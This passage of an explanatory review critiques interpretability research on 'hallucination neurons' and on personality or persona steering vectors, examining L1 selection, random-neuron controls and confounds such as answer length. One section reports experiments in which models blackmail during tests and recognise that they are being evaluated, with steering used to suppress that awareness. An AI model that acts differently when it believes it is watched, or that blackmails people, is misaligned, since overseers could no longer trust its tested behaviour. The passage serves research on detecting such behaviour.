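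The same system shows why tracing and editing can disagree. Corrupting the input from X = 1 to X = 0 makes the output fall to 0. Restoring either A or B to 1 then recovers the output completely, so each has an indirect effect equal to the total effect. A researcher who traced only A could conclude that the information is there and miss that it is also in B. An editor who wants the output to be 1 for every input can fix either part at 1, so the edit's success doesn't show which part normally produces the output. To make the output always 0, the editor would have to change both.

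If at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can only reduce the number that do. In this example it was obvious which interventions to add. In a language model, two components may back each other up on some prompts but not others, and researchers don't know beforehand which components or which prompts. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and about 166 million sets of three, too many to test on a wide range of prompts.

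## Hallucination neurons: a claim of 2025 and its test in 2026

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate. They called these H-neurons, and claimed that changing their activity changed the model's behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on two small models, one of which Gao and colleagues had also studied. They asked whether the search had found where a model produces hallucinations or only neurons that predict them well.

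### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported a well-known precedent in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, then fitted a sentiment classifier to its activations with an L1 penalty, which sets most of the weights to zero. One unit stood out, and a threshold on it alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Fixing this unit at 1 while the network generated text made the reviews mostly positive, and fixing it at −1 made them mostly negative.

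Radford and colleagues suggested that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment was in this one unit. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed it from the classifier's inputs, accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of shorter reviews, the unit alone scored 88.5%, and most of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of 100 units scored higher.

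Comparing a hundred units with one favours the hundred, and 88.5% from a single unit is still remarkable. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that the unit is not unique, since a classifier can detect sentiment about as well without it. They left the network intact, so they did not challenge the finding that the unit affects what the network writes.

### How Gao and colleagues chose the neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times with some randomness in the answers. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without admitting ignorance, which excluded lucky guesses and occasional slips. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as a name or a date.

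They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to its layer's output. Neuron j has an activation z and a set of outgoing weights w, and the layer's total output is the vector h. The score is

contribution of neuron j = |z| × ‖w‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron with activation 3 and outgoing weights of length 0.2, in a layer whose output has length 12, scores 0.6/12, or 5%. The score ignores direction, so two neurons that cancel each other out can both score highly.

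For each response, they averaged a neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from the answer tokens of true answers and from the other tokens in both kinds of response. This was meant to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or whenever it writes at all. They gave the classifier an L1 penalty and called the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

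The strength of the penalty determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included TriviaQA performance to keep out neurons that the model needs for general purposes. Because they chose the penalty partly for good TriviaQA performance after suppression, that performance is not independent evidence that the H-neurons are separate from other abilities.

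Gao and colleagues made three claims about the neurons in six models. The first was that the classifier also detected hallucinations on two other question sets, NQ-Open (questions people had typed into a search engine) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The second, causal claim was that multiplying the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 changed how readily the models went along with false premises, misleading context, a user's doubts and unsafe requests. They called this tendency over-compliance and argued that models hallucinate because they tend to give an answer rather than disappoint the user. The third claim was that the neurons emerge in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and not in the later training that turns it into an assistant.

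### Why an L1 penalty picks one of two similar neurons

Suppose that neurons A and B always have the same activation, and that a classifier needs a total weight of 1 on this shared signal. It can divide the weight between them in any way without changing a single prediction, so the penalty alone decides:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
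| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so a tiny difference between the neurons decides which one gets the weight. If B's activation is 1% larger than A's, B needs a weight of only 0.99 to have the same effect as A with a weight of 1, so the L1 penalty is lowest when B gets all the weight. In another sample of questions, noise might make A's activation 1% larger, and the classifier would pick A alone. Each time, the researcher would get a short list of neurons that predicts well, with no sign that it narrowly excluded an equally good neuron.

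Cavus and colleagues cite Zou and Hastie (2005), who addressed this problem by combining the two penalties so that similar variables tend to be kept or dropped together. The selected neuron does carry the signal here, but so do neurons that the classifier left out. Weights in brain-wide association studies have a different problem, because a measurement there can get a large weight merely for cancelling noise.

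### The five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma with further medical training. Each model has about 4 billion parameters and 348,160 neurons, in 34 layers of 10,240. They took 2,000 questions from each of the same three collections and kept those that the model answered correctly either ten times or never. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so their "hallucinated" group may include questions that the model refused to answer.

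The classifiers kept two to nine neurons. Cavus and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's results were slightly lower. They conclude that detection replicated and exceeded the original margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare AUROC margins with accuracy margins, which are on different scales. Still, a classifier using only eight of 348,160 neurons predicted errors on biomedical questions almost perfectly.

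Three of the diagnostics ask whether the selected neurons are the only ones that could have been on the list. The first looks for unselected neurons whose scores rise and fall with those of a selected neuron. Another repeats the selection five times on resampled data and compares the lists by their Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The remaining check refits the classifier with an L2 penalty and looks at whether the same neurons get the largest weights. Gemma's results all crossed the warning thresholds:

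| Diagnostic | Warning threshold | TriviaQA (10 neurons) | BioASQ (8 neurons) | NQ-Open (4 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean Jaccard index across resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons also ranked highest under L2 | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

TriviaQA has ten neurons here because Cavus and colleagues ran these checks on a repeat of the experiment, which selected ten instead of nine.

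The Jaccard index makes the lists look less stable than they are. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons, and even the threshold of 0.7 requires them to share only 82%. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found nearly the same average, 0.467, when they changed only the random seed, the number that controls the randomness in fitting a classifier. They took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The overlap is good evidence of that, since random lists would hardly ever overlap, but a third or more of each list still depended on the arbitrary choice of seed.

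The other two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variation, so the unselected neuron may not be a full substitute. The L1 and L2 rankings should disagree if the neurons come in correlated groups, because the L2 penalty spreads the weight over the whole group and no member ranks very high. Their disagreement therefore largely repeats the finding about correlation. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as rules of thumb.

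### Overlap between datasets

The fifth diagnostic compares the neurons selected on different datasets. Gemma's ten neurons for TriviaQA and eight for BioASQ have four in common, which leaves 14 different neurons and a Jaccard index of 4/14, or 0.286. If both lists were random draws from all 348,160 neurons, the expected overlap would be

10 × 8 / 348,160 ≈ 0.0002 neurons,

and the probability of four shared neurons is about 2 in 10¹⁷. Overlap by chance would be plausible only if both lists came from a pool of roughly 20 neurons, because 10 × 8 / 20 = 4.

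The two lists clearly have something in common, but this calculation doesn't identify what it is. Unless researchers rescale the scores first, an L1 penalty favours neurons whose scores vary widely, because these need only a small weight. The same few highly variable neurons might then appear on many lists, including lists for traits unrelated to hallucination. Selecting neurons for an unrelated property of the answers, such as their length, would show whether this happens.

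The lists for TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one neuron, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open share none, so no neuron is on all three. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 recurs most often, appearing on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for further experiments but have not yet removed it alone.

The classifiers transferred between datasets better than the lists of neurons did. The classifier trained on NQ-Open shared no neurons with the BioASQ list, yet it detected hallucinations on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809. A classifier can therefore read much the same signal from different neurons, as with the sentiment neuron.

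### Random neurons as detectors

If the signal is widespread, neurons picked at random should also detect it. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested this on medical questions with four models, three of them specialised in medicine. In each model they took the layer where detection worked best and compared its individually most predictive neurons with random ones. The selected neurons did better only in sets of fewer than about 50. With around 300 neurons, both kinds of set did equally well, and 500 random neurons did at least as well as the entire layer. The most predictive neurons also changed with token position, with at most about three of the top 50 at one position remaining in the top 50 at another.

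These results should be discounted somewhat, because the scores pool four collections of questions of very different difficulty. The model BioMistral was wrong on 61% of the questions in one collection and 4.5% in another. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which collection a question came from, and random neurons may be enough for that. Based on the published error rates, a probe that did only this would have an AUROC of about 0.72 for BioMistral and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, another of the models. The actual scores were 0.81 and 0.77. Within the two collections of exam questions, PMC-LLaMA's detectors scored only about 0.6. The comparison is good evidence that selecting neurons matters little for this mixed task, but weaker evidence about hallucination itself.

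To find the limits of transfer, Vaddi and Vaddi trained detectors on six kinds of task, including general knowledge, law, moral judgements and finding flaws in code, and tested each detector on all six. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. They concluded that different domains have different hallucination neurons.

Another explanation is that the detectors had learned something specific to each task. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong label in a classification task. Suppose a model says "yes" too often in one task, so most of its errors are "yes" answers. Neurons that are active when it says "yes" will then predict errors. In a task where the model says "no" too often, the same neurons will predict correct answers. This could explain the transfer scores well below chance, such as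 0.21 from code to moral judgements in one model, even if there were no hallucination neurons in either domain.

### Suppression compared with what?

A detector can be useful without being a cause, so the causal experiment matters more for the claim about location. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and measured the share of correct answers to 500 questions. As a control, they did the same with random neurons, taking an equal number from each layer:

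| Condition | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing the selected neurons had a significant effect on both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), which suppressing random neurons did not reproduce. But both p values come from comparing suppression with no intervention. They are evidence that suppressing these neurons has an effect, which might be true of many sets of neurons. The claim about location requires a comparison between the selected and the random neurons, and the researchers report no test of that difference.

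For Gemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and zeroing the random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of only five questions in 500. For MedGemma, zeroing the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the 0.9-point drop that the paper attributes to the selected ones. If a random set can change accuracy that much, the smaller drop is unremarkable. The random figures also have no error bars, so readers cannot tell how much they would vary between random sets.

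The p values may also be too small. They come from McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose verdict changed and tests whether more changed in one direction than in the other. A fall from 0.496 to 0.472 is a net loss of 12 correct answers in 500, which gives p < 0.001 only if 12 answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The test more likely used all 2,500 answers from the experiment's five runs. Accuracy would vary by about 2.2 points between runs with fresh questions, but it varied by less than one, which suggests that the runs reused the same questions. McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, so counting each one five times could make the p values too small.

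Silencing these neurons lowered accuracy, which also fits poorly with the idea that they drive the model to make things up. If they did, silencing them should have made it more accurate, or at least more willing to say that it didn't know. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so some of the fall could be the model declining to answer, which would support the original theory. They acknowledge that it could equally be general damage, because they did not test the models' other abilities. They also silenced neurons with negative weights, which are more active in correct answers, and that might well have done harm.

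Two other teams compared selected and random neurons directly and found no clear difference. Vankadaru and colleagues changed the activations of both kinds and measured how far the model's output moved. Changing the selected neurons moved it 0.0042 more than changing the random ones (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096), and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons after correction. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinations, so those tests could have missed a real effect. Vaddi and Vaddi found that zeroing the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.316), while zeroing random neurons changed it by about zero.

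### A test that would settle it

Researchers could draw 999 random sets of neurons that match the selected neurons in number per layer and in the size of their contributions. Without the second match, the test would be too easy to pass, because a typical random neuron contributes very little. The researchers would silence each set on the same questions, count how many sets lowered accuracy at least as much as the selected neurons did, and turn that count into a p value, as in the comparison of a trained network with random copies.

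*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which studies neurons associated with invented references, uses a small version of this design. It repeats the random control five times and checks that the output keeps its required format, so that a garbled answer doesn't count as an effect on hallucination. Five random sets are enough to reveal a badly misleading control, but ranking the result against them cannot give a p value below 1/6.

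Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions. If silencing the selected and the random neurons led to different verdicts on 10% of questions, they would have needed about 7,800 for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. As a further control that would test location directly, they suggest silencing unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If this had the same effect, the function would belong to the wider group of correlated neurons, not specifically to the selected ones.

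Even if a set of neurons clearly outperformed random neurons in a test, that would not show what the neurons do. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes an experiment that silenced 200 features of a sparse autoencoder to look for what makes a model refuse when it should. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than for random features. But when a second model checked the answers, the share of wrong answers about familiar subjects had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 8% to zero. The intervention had made the model invent more rather than judge its own knowledge better. Researchers therefore need to count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

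### Which of the original claims survive

The detection claim holds for short factual questions. A handful of neurons can predict a model's errors well, and detectors trained on one set of these questions work to some extent on others. Vaddi and Vaddi's results are evidence against a single detector working for every kind of task. The evidence also counts against the idea that hallucination happens in the selected neurons, since other neurons carry much of the same signal and the selection changes with the sample. The knowledge neurons described earlier had the same weakness, and researchers could also find them for ordinary grammar.

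The causal claim is harder to judge because the three teams didn't repeat Gao and colleagues' tests of over-compliance. They measured factual accuracy or, in Vankadaru and colleagues' case, changes in the answers to medical questions. Neurons that make a model more compliant could have a large effect on over-compliance and hardly any on accuracy, because a model that lacks a fact won't become accurate by becoming more cautious. The later experiments therefore neither support nor undermine the over-compliance result. Gao and colleagues wrote that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough for effective control, and in their smallest model one form of compliance first rose and then fell as they amplified the neurons.

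The later tests did not address the claim about pretraining either. Gao and colleagues applied their classifiers to the models as they were before assistant training, and detection stayed well above chance in all six. They also found that this training had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. On a scale where 0.5 is average and 1 is the least changed, the H-neurons' mean score was about 0.97 in one Mistral model but just above 0.58 in some others. This is reasonable evidence that information about likely errors is present before assistant training. It does not show that pretraining created a special set of neurons for hallucination, because a signal spread over thousands of neurons would produce the same result.

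Gao and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Cavus and colleagues, whose paper was only weeks old in early October 2026.

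## Personality traits as neurons or directions in language models

Researchers have looked for personality traits inside language models, such as extraversion, neuroticism or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some assign a trait to a set of neurons, as Gao and colleagues did with hallucination. Others assign it to a direction, which can draw on every unit in a layer. Both must define the trait by examples, which usually differ in other ways too.

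### How a trait direction is made

The usual recipe needs one set of texts that show the trait and another set that suppress it. Researchers run both through the model, record the activations h at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean of h (trait shown) − mean of h (trait suppressed).

They can then monitor the trait in a new text by computing v·h, or steer the model by adding αv to its activations.

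Suppose a layer has only two units. The activation of one rises with the friendliness of an answer, and the activation of the other rises with its length. The model answers two questions, once in a friendly manner and once coldly:

| | Friendly answer | Cold answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | (2, 4) | (0, 1) |
| **Question 2** | (4, 6) | (2, 1) |
| **Mean** | (3, 5) | (1, 1) |

The difference between the means is v = (3, 5) − (1, 1) = (2, 4). The friendly answers happened to be longer, so v puts twice as much weight on length as on friendliness. A short friendly answer with activations (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 4×1 = 10, while a long cold one with activations (1, 5) scores 2×1 + 4×5 = 22. The monitor therefore ranks the cold answer as friendlier, and steering with v makes answers longer as well as friendlier. If the researchers had matched the lengths, the means might have been (3, 3) and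 (1, 3). Then v would have been (2, 0), and the friendly answer would have scored 6 and the cold one 2.

Style prompts change the length of a model's answers. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), a prompt to be engaging led to the longer answer in 74.6% of comparisons, and a prompt to be efficient did so in 20.9%. Longer answers also tended to win on friendliness and empathy. A judge scoring steered answers may therefore mistake extra length for friendliness, and so seem to confirm a friendliness direction that mostly changes length.

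Some published contrast pairs differ in several ways at once. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about the quarter. The answers will differ in medium, reader and vocabulary, and probably in length. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) controls its pairs more carefully, matching each for length, topic and syntax. It uses 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five, psychology's standard set of broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

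The sentence pairs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) differ only in the last word, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". This rules out length as an explanation, but the direction may encode the word "happy" rather than a tendency to write happily. Matching the pairs can't rule out every alternative explanation, because a trait shows up in text only through particular words.

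A wide gap between the two sets of activations doesn't indicate a good direction either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap and how well steering worked. In the two-unit example, the difference in length widened the gap without adding any friendliness.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the method so that it needs only a trait's name and a short description. They focused on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, another language model wrote 40 questions likely to bring it out, along with opposing system prompts (standing instructions given before the user's question). They used half of the questions to extract the vector and kept the other half for evaluation.

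The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer for the trait from 0 to 100 and discarded answers that didn't match their system prompt. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, took the difference at every layer, and chose the layer where steering worked best. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses much the same procedure but fixes one layer, about halfway through the model, for all traits, which leaves less room to pick the best-looking result.

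Adding a persona vector increased the trait, and adding more of it had a larger effect. Subtracting the vector reduced the trait but also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Chen and colleagues had more success adding the vector while training the model on data that would normally instil the trait. Training then needed to shift the activations less in that direction, and the model showed less of the trait once the vector was removed.

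To monitor traits, Chen and colleagues measured the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its projection on the persona vector correlated with the trait score of the answer that followed at 0.75 to 0.83. But they acknowledge that most of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, such as those that encourage the trait and those that discourage it.

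A correlation this high can arise even if the vector cannot rank prompts of the same type. Suppose that encouraging prompts have an average projection of 10 and an average trait score of 80, and discouraging prompts have averages of 0 and 20. Within each type, the projections have a standard deviation of 2 and the scores one of 15, with no relationship between them. The correlation over all prompts is still

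5 × 30 / (√(5² + 2²) × √(30² + 15²)) ≈ 0.83,

where 5 and 30 are half the distances between the averages. Such a monitor would detect an instruction to flatter, which anyone can read in the prompt, but not a gradual drift towards flattery under an ordinary prompt.

Chen and colleagues had human raters check the judge, and they also compared traits with one another. After further training, a model's movement along a trait's vector correlated with the change in that trait at 0.76 to 0.97, and with changes in other traits at 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors were generally more closely related to their own traits, but the ranges overlap, so some vectors predicted a different trait nearly as well.

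Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and "steerable" if it started lower and gained at least 10. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering raised the scores for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy the most.

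Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults, not on the defaults themselves. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, which stops at 100, so a trait that starts at 92 can gain at most eight points however good its vector is. They only added vectors, and subtracting the vector of a trait the model shows by default would be a better test of whether the direction carries that default.

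### Trait neurons

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for the Big Five personality traits in individual neurons, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each statement describes. This tests whether the model recognises extraversion in a sentence, not whether the model is extraverted.

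Probes could identify the right trait from the activations at every layer from about a fifth of the way through the model to the last. To find selective neurons, Harada and Hamada ranked the 60 statements by each neuron's activation and checked whether the statements about one trait came out on top. The most selective neurons were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19 of the model's 32. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, also found most of their "persona neurons" in the middle layers, though they selected neurons that were active more often when the model acted out a trait. Probes can therefore identify a trait in many more layers than those where the selective neurons are concentrated.

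Each trait has only 12 of the 60 statements, so some neurons will look selective by chance. If each neuron's ranking of the statements were random, the top three would all belong to a given trait with a probability of (12/60) × (11/59) × (10/58), or 0.6%, which is about 2,950 of the model's 458,752 neurons. Harada and Hamada also found that the sets of neurons for different traits overlap much less than random sets would, and took this as a sign of separate groups. But the selection method itself keeps the overlap low, because a neuron that ranks the extraversion statements highest cannot also rank the conscientiousness statements highest.

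Harada and Hamada then forced neurons selective for one trait to very high values and those selective for the true trait to very low ones. When they did this to the top 30% of neurons in layer 16, the probe's prediction switched to the target trait in over 80% of cases for some traits. This is not very surprising, because the probe reads the activations they had just set to indicate the target. The model's own answers were harder to change. They had to alter 30% of the neurons in the whole model, about 138,000, and even then the success rate reached only about 50%. Attempts to move the answer to agreeableness or negative emotionality (their questionnaire's name for neuroticism) often produced "extraversion" instead. Altering layer 16 alone hardly ever produced the intended answer, even though the probe was most accurate there.

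The researchers did not repeat the intervention with random neurons, and they used the same 60 statements to select neurons and to test them. The results are good evidence that traits can be read from the model's neurons, but weak evidence that a small group of neurons is devoted to each trait, given how many neurons the researchers had to alter.

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the side effects of an earlier method, NPTI, which changes about 20,000 neurons per trait in the same Llama model. The unaltered model solved 75% of a set of mathematical word problems. The score fell by an average of 16 percentage points when NPTI strengthened a trait and 41 points when it weakened one. When it weakened openness, the model solved only about 9%.

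Zheng and colleagues' own method alters about 1,400 neurons per trait. It selects a neuron only if its average activation differs between high-trait and low-trait texts by more than 0.8 standard deviations and the raw difference is among the largest 0.5%. With this method, the average losses in mathematics fell to 10 points when a trait was strengthened and 5 when one was weakened. The method scored 9.11 out of 10 for expressing traits, compared with NPTI's 9.43, and its answers were somewhat less fluent.

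Part of the improvement may come from gentler steering. Zheng and colleagues measured the losses at a strength of 0.8, where the trait score was 8.02 in their comparison of strengths. A fair comparison would set both methods to produce the same amount of the trait and then measure the losses.

The number of neurons is small because the method selects only half a percent of each layer. That is about 72 of a layer's 14,336 neurons, or about 1,430 over the 20 layers used. The first filter is better evidence of where the trait is. In the first layer used in each model, between 21% and 50% of the neurons passed it, depending on the model and trait. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many of the neurons NPTI alters are unrelated to personality, but their figures fit better with a signal so widespread that researchers can steer the model with a small part of it.

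### New wording and new situations

If a direction or neuron represents a trait, it should respond to the trait in words and settings that the researchers did not use to find it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested this with features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a DeepSeek model. For each Big Five trait they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each pair responding to the same situation. They looked for features active in at least 80 more texts of one kind than of the other, and then reworded all the texts.

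All five selected features stayed above that cut-off, but by different margins. The difference for conscientiousness rose from 316 texts to 329, while it fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness. On this evidence, the conscientiousness feature depends little on particular wording, while the neuroticism feature depends on it a good deal.

They also steered the model while it gave advice in a separate set of situations. Steering with the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and reversing its sign lowered the share to 40%. All five features moved the choices in the expected order, but for openness the results for the two signs differed by less than three percentage points, which barely counts as control.

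Wei and colleagues selected persona neurons separately for 30 conversation topics. When they plotted the patterns, the greatest distance between two topics for the same trait was comparable to the distance between different traits. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of topic, because 30 topics make 435 pairs and the greatest of 435 distances will be large. But similar topics lay close together, which noise would not produce. Choosing neurons to suit the topic raised the average trait score only from 9.43 to 9.59 out of 10, so neurons selected without regard to topic already worked well in this test.

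Directions have a similar problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering transfers unevenly to new tasks, depending on how naturally the trait fits the task. It warns that monitoring with these vectors may work on texts similar to those they were extracted from but be unreliable on other texts.

### Random and unrelated directions

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disturb it, and its behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the trait. To check for this, researchers can steer with random vectors of the same length as the trait vector. In a layer of 4,096 units, the cosine between a random vector and the trait vector (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The random vector therefore disturbs the model by the same amount while adding almost none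 of the trait.

This control is fairly lenient. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. The difference between any two sets of real texts tends to lie along these high-variance directions, and later layers may be more sensitive to them. A stricter control applies the whole recipe to pairs of texts about something else, then rescales the resulting vector to the same length. The matched sets of random neurons proposed for the hallucination study serve the same purpose.

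Developers sometimes steer a model to make it less aware that it is being tested, to see whether it behaves worse when it takes a situation to be real. According to gentic.news, a replication by the UK's AI Security Institute on the open model GLM-5 found that unrelated vectors, such as one about placing items on shelves, could change the rate of blackmail as much as vectors about evaluation. The site describes random or unrelated vectors as the standard control in such tests and concludes that this baseline is now in doubt. A better conclusion would be that the control worked, because an effect that the shelf vector also produces is no evidence about awareness of being tested.

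Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), published with the model, reports an experiment of this kind in which steering nearly eliminated the model's statements that it was being tested for blackmail, but signs of the same awareness remained common in its activations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and used an "activation oracle" to describe the activations in words. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested reasoning about a test. Under this rule, if the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens and the errors were independent, 64% of transcripts would count as aware even if none were (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The fall under steering is easier to interpret than the level that remains, provided that random and unrelated vectors of the same size cause a smaller fall.

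### Other traits and general ability

A vector that changes the trait it was made for may change other traits as much. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference, and tested them on 50 tasks for an AI agent. The autonomy vector worked well, reducing requests for help from the user from an average of 1.04 per task to 0.12 and increasing other actions, such as running code or searching the web, from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five vectors mainly affected the model's tendency to act alone or defer to the user. Even the deference vector made the model ask the user less often, although Yap counts asking as a sign of deference.

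Some of this overlap comes from the measurements. Yap scores a task as autonomous if the model never asks the user and as deferential if it asks at least once, so one score is the exact reverse of the other. The other three scores also come from counts of actions. Even if the five vectors did control five separate traits, these measures could hardly show it.

Another of Yap's results doesn't depend on this overlap. Probes predicted attitude to risk and eagerness to use tools almost equally well from the same layer (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but the vectors for the two traits had different effects. The vector for tools increased the model's use of tools, while the vector for risk only made the model do less, without redirecting its behaviour.

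Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs of steerable traits, both scores were more than 20 points lower than when each vector was used alone. They attributed this to interference between traits. But they added both vectors at full strength, and the sum of two equally long vectors at right angles is 1.41 times as long as either, so the larger size alone might explain some of the drops. Adding one trait vector and one random vector would distinguish between the two explanations.

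An intervention can also look successful because only the valid answers are scored. Zhang and colleagues compared their features with ordinary mean-difference vectors. If invalid answers are ignored, the most impressive result in the experiment is that of the mean-difference vector for neuroticism, which raised the share of neurotic choices from 21% to 93%. But only 14% of the answers were coherent enough to contain a valid choice.

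### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Many studies score a model's personality with a questionnaire written for people. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2025) in which giving a model a persona changed its self-reports but had only a weak effect on its behaviour in concrete situations. A direction that makes a model agree with "I am outgoing" may therefore change only how the model describes itself.

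Zhang and colleagues applied their own features to a broader set of social tasks. Strengthening extraversion improved expressive skill and perspective-taking but worsened the management of details. Strengthening neuroticism weakened rule-following but improved creative skill and, less predictably, social warmth. They find these patterns consistent with research on human personality. The changes show that the features affect more than questionnaire answers, but the researchers tested each trait on many abilities and could look for a match in a large literature. Predictions fixed before the experiment would have made the agreement more convincing.

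Methods can also rank differently on the two kinds of measure. Zheng and colleagues' method came close to NPTI on written answers but did much worse at reproducing the questionnaire answers of 300 real people, with a total error of 6.75 compared with 3.50 for NPTI. NPTI had an advantage on the questionnaire because its developers had used answers to a shorter one to guide their choice of neurons.

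### Repeating the extraction

Repeating the recipe with a new random seed or new examples should produce much the same direction. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tested this with a method that divides one difference between texts into several vectors. With a different seed, the method found the same broad families of concepts, such as disease and signalling pathways in medical questions, but the number of vectors and the breadth of the individual concepts changed. As with the hallucination neurons, the broad signal was more stable than its individual parts.

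Directions that agree across repetitions may still encode something other than the trait. If the friendly answers are longer than the cold ones in every repetition, every direction will encode length. Even a stable direction need not be the only one that works. If the later layers ignore some direction w, steering with v and steering with v + w have identical effects on the output, though the two vectors may look very different. Researchers therefore can't tell from behaviour alone which of these vectors, if any, the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* is named for this kind of ambiguity.

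### Two interpretability illusions

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) raised doubts about directions before persona vectors were introduced. It examined the common practice of naming a neuron after the sentences that activate it most, using several datasets that included encyclopaedia articles, books and questions. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often suggested a simple concept, but its top sentences in another suggested a different one. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons.

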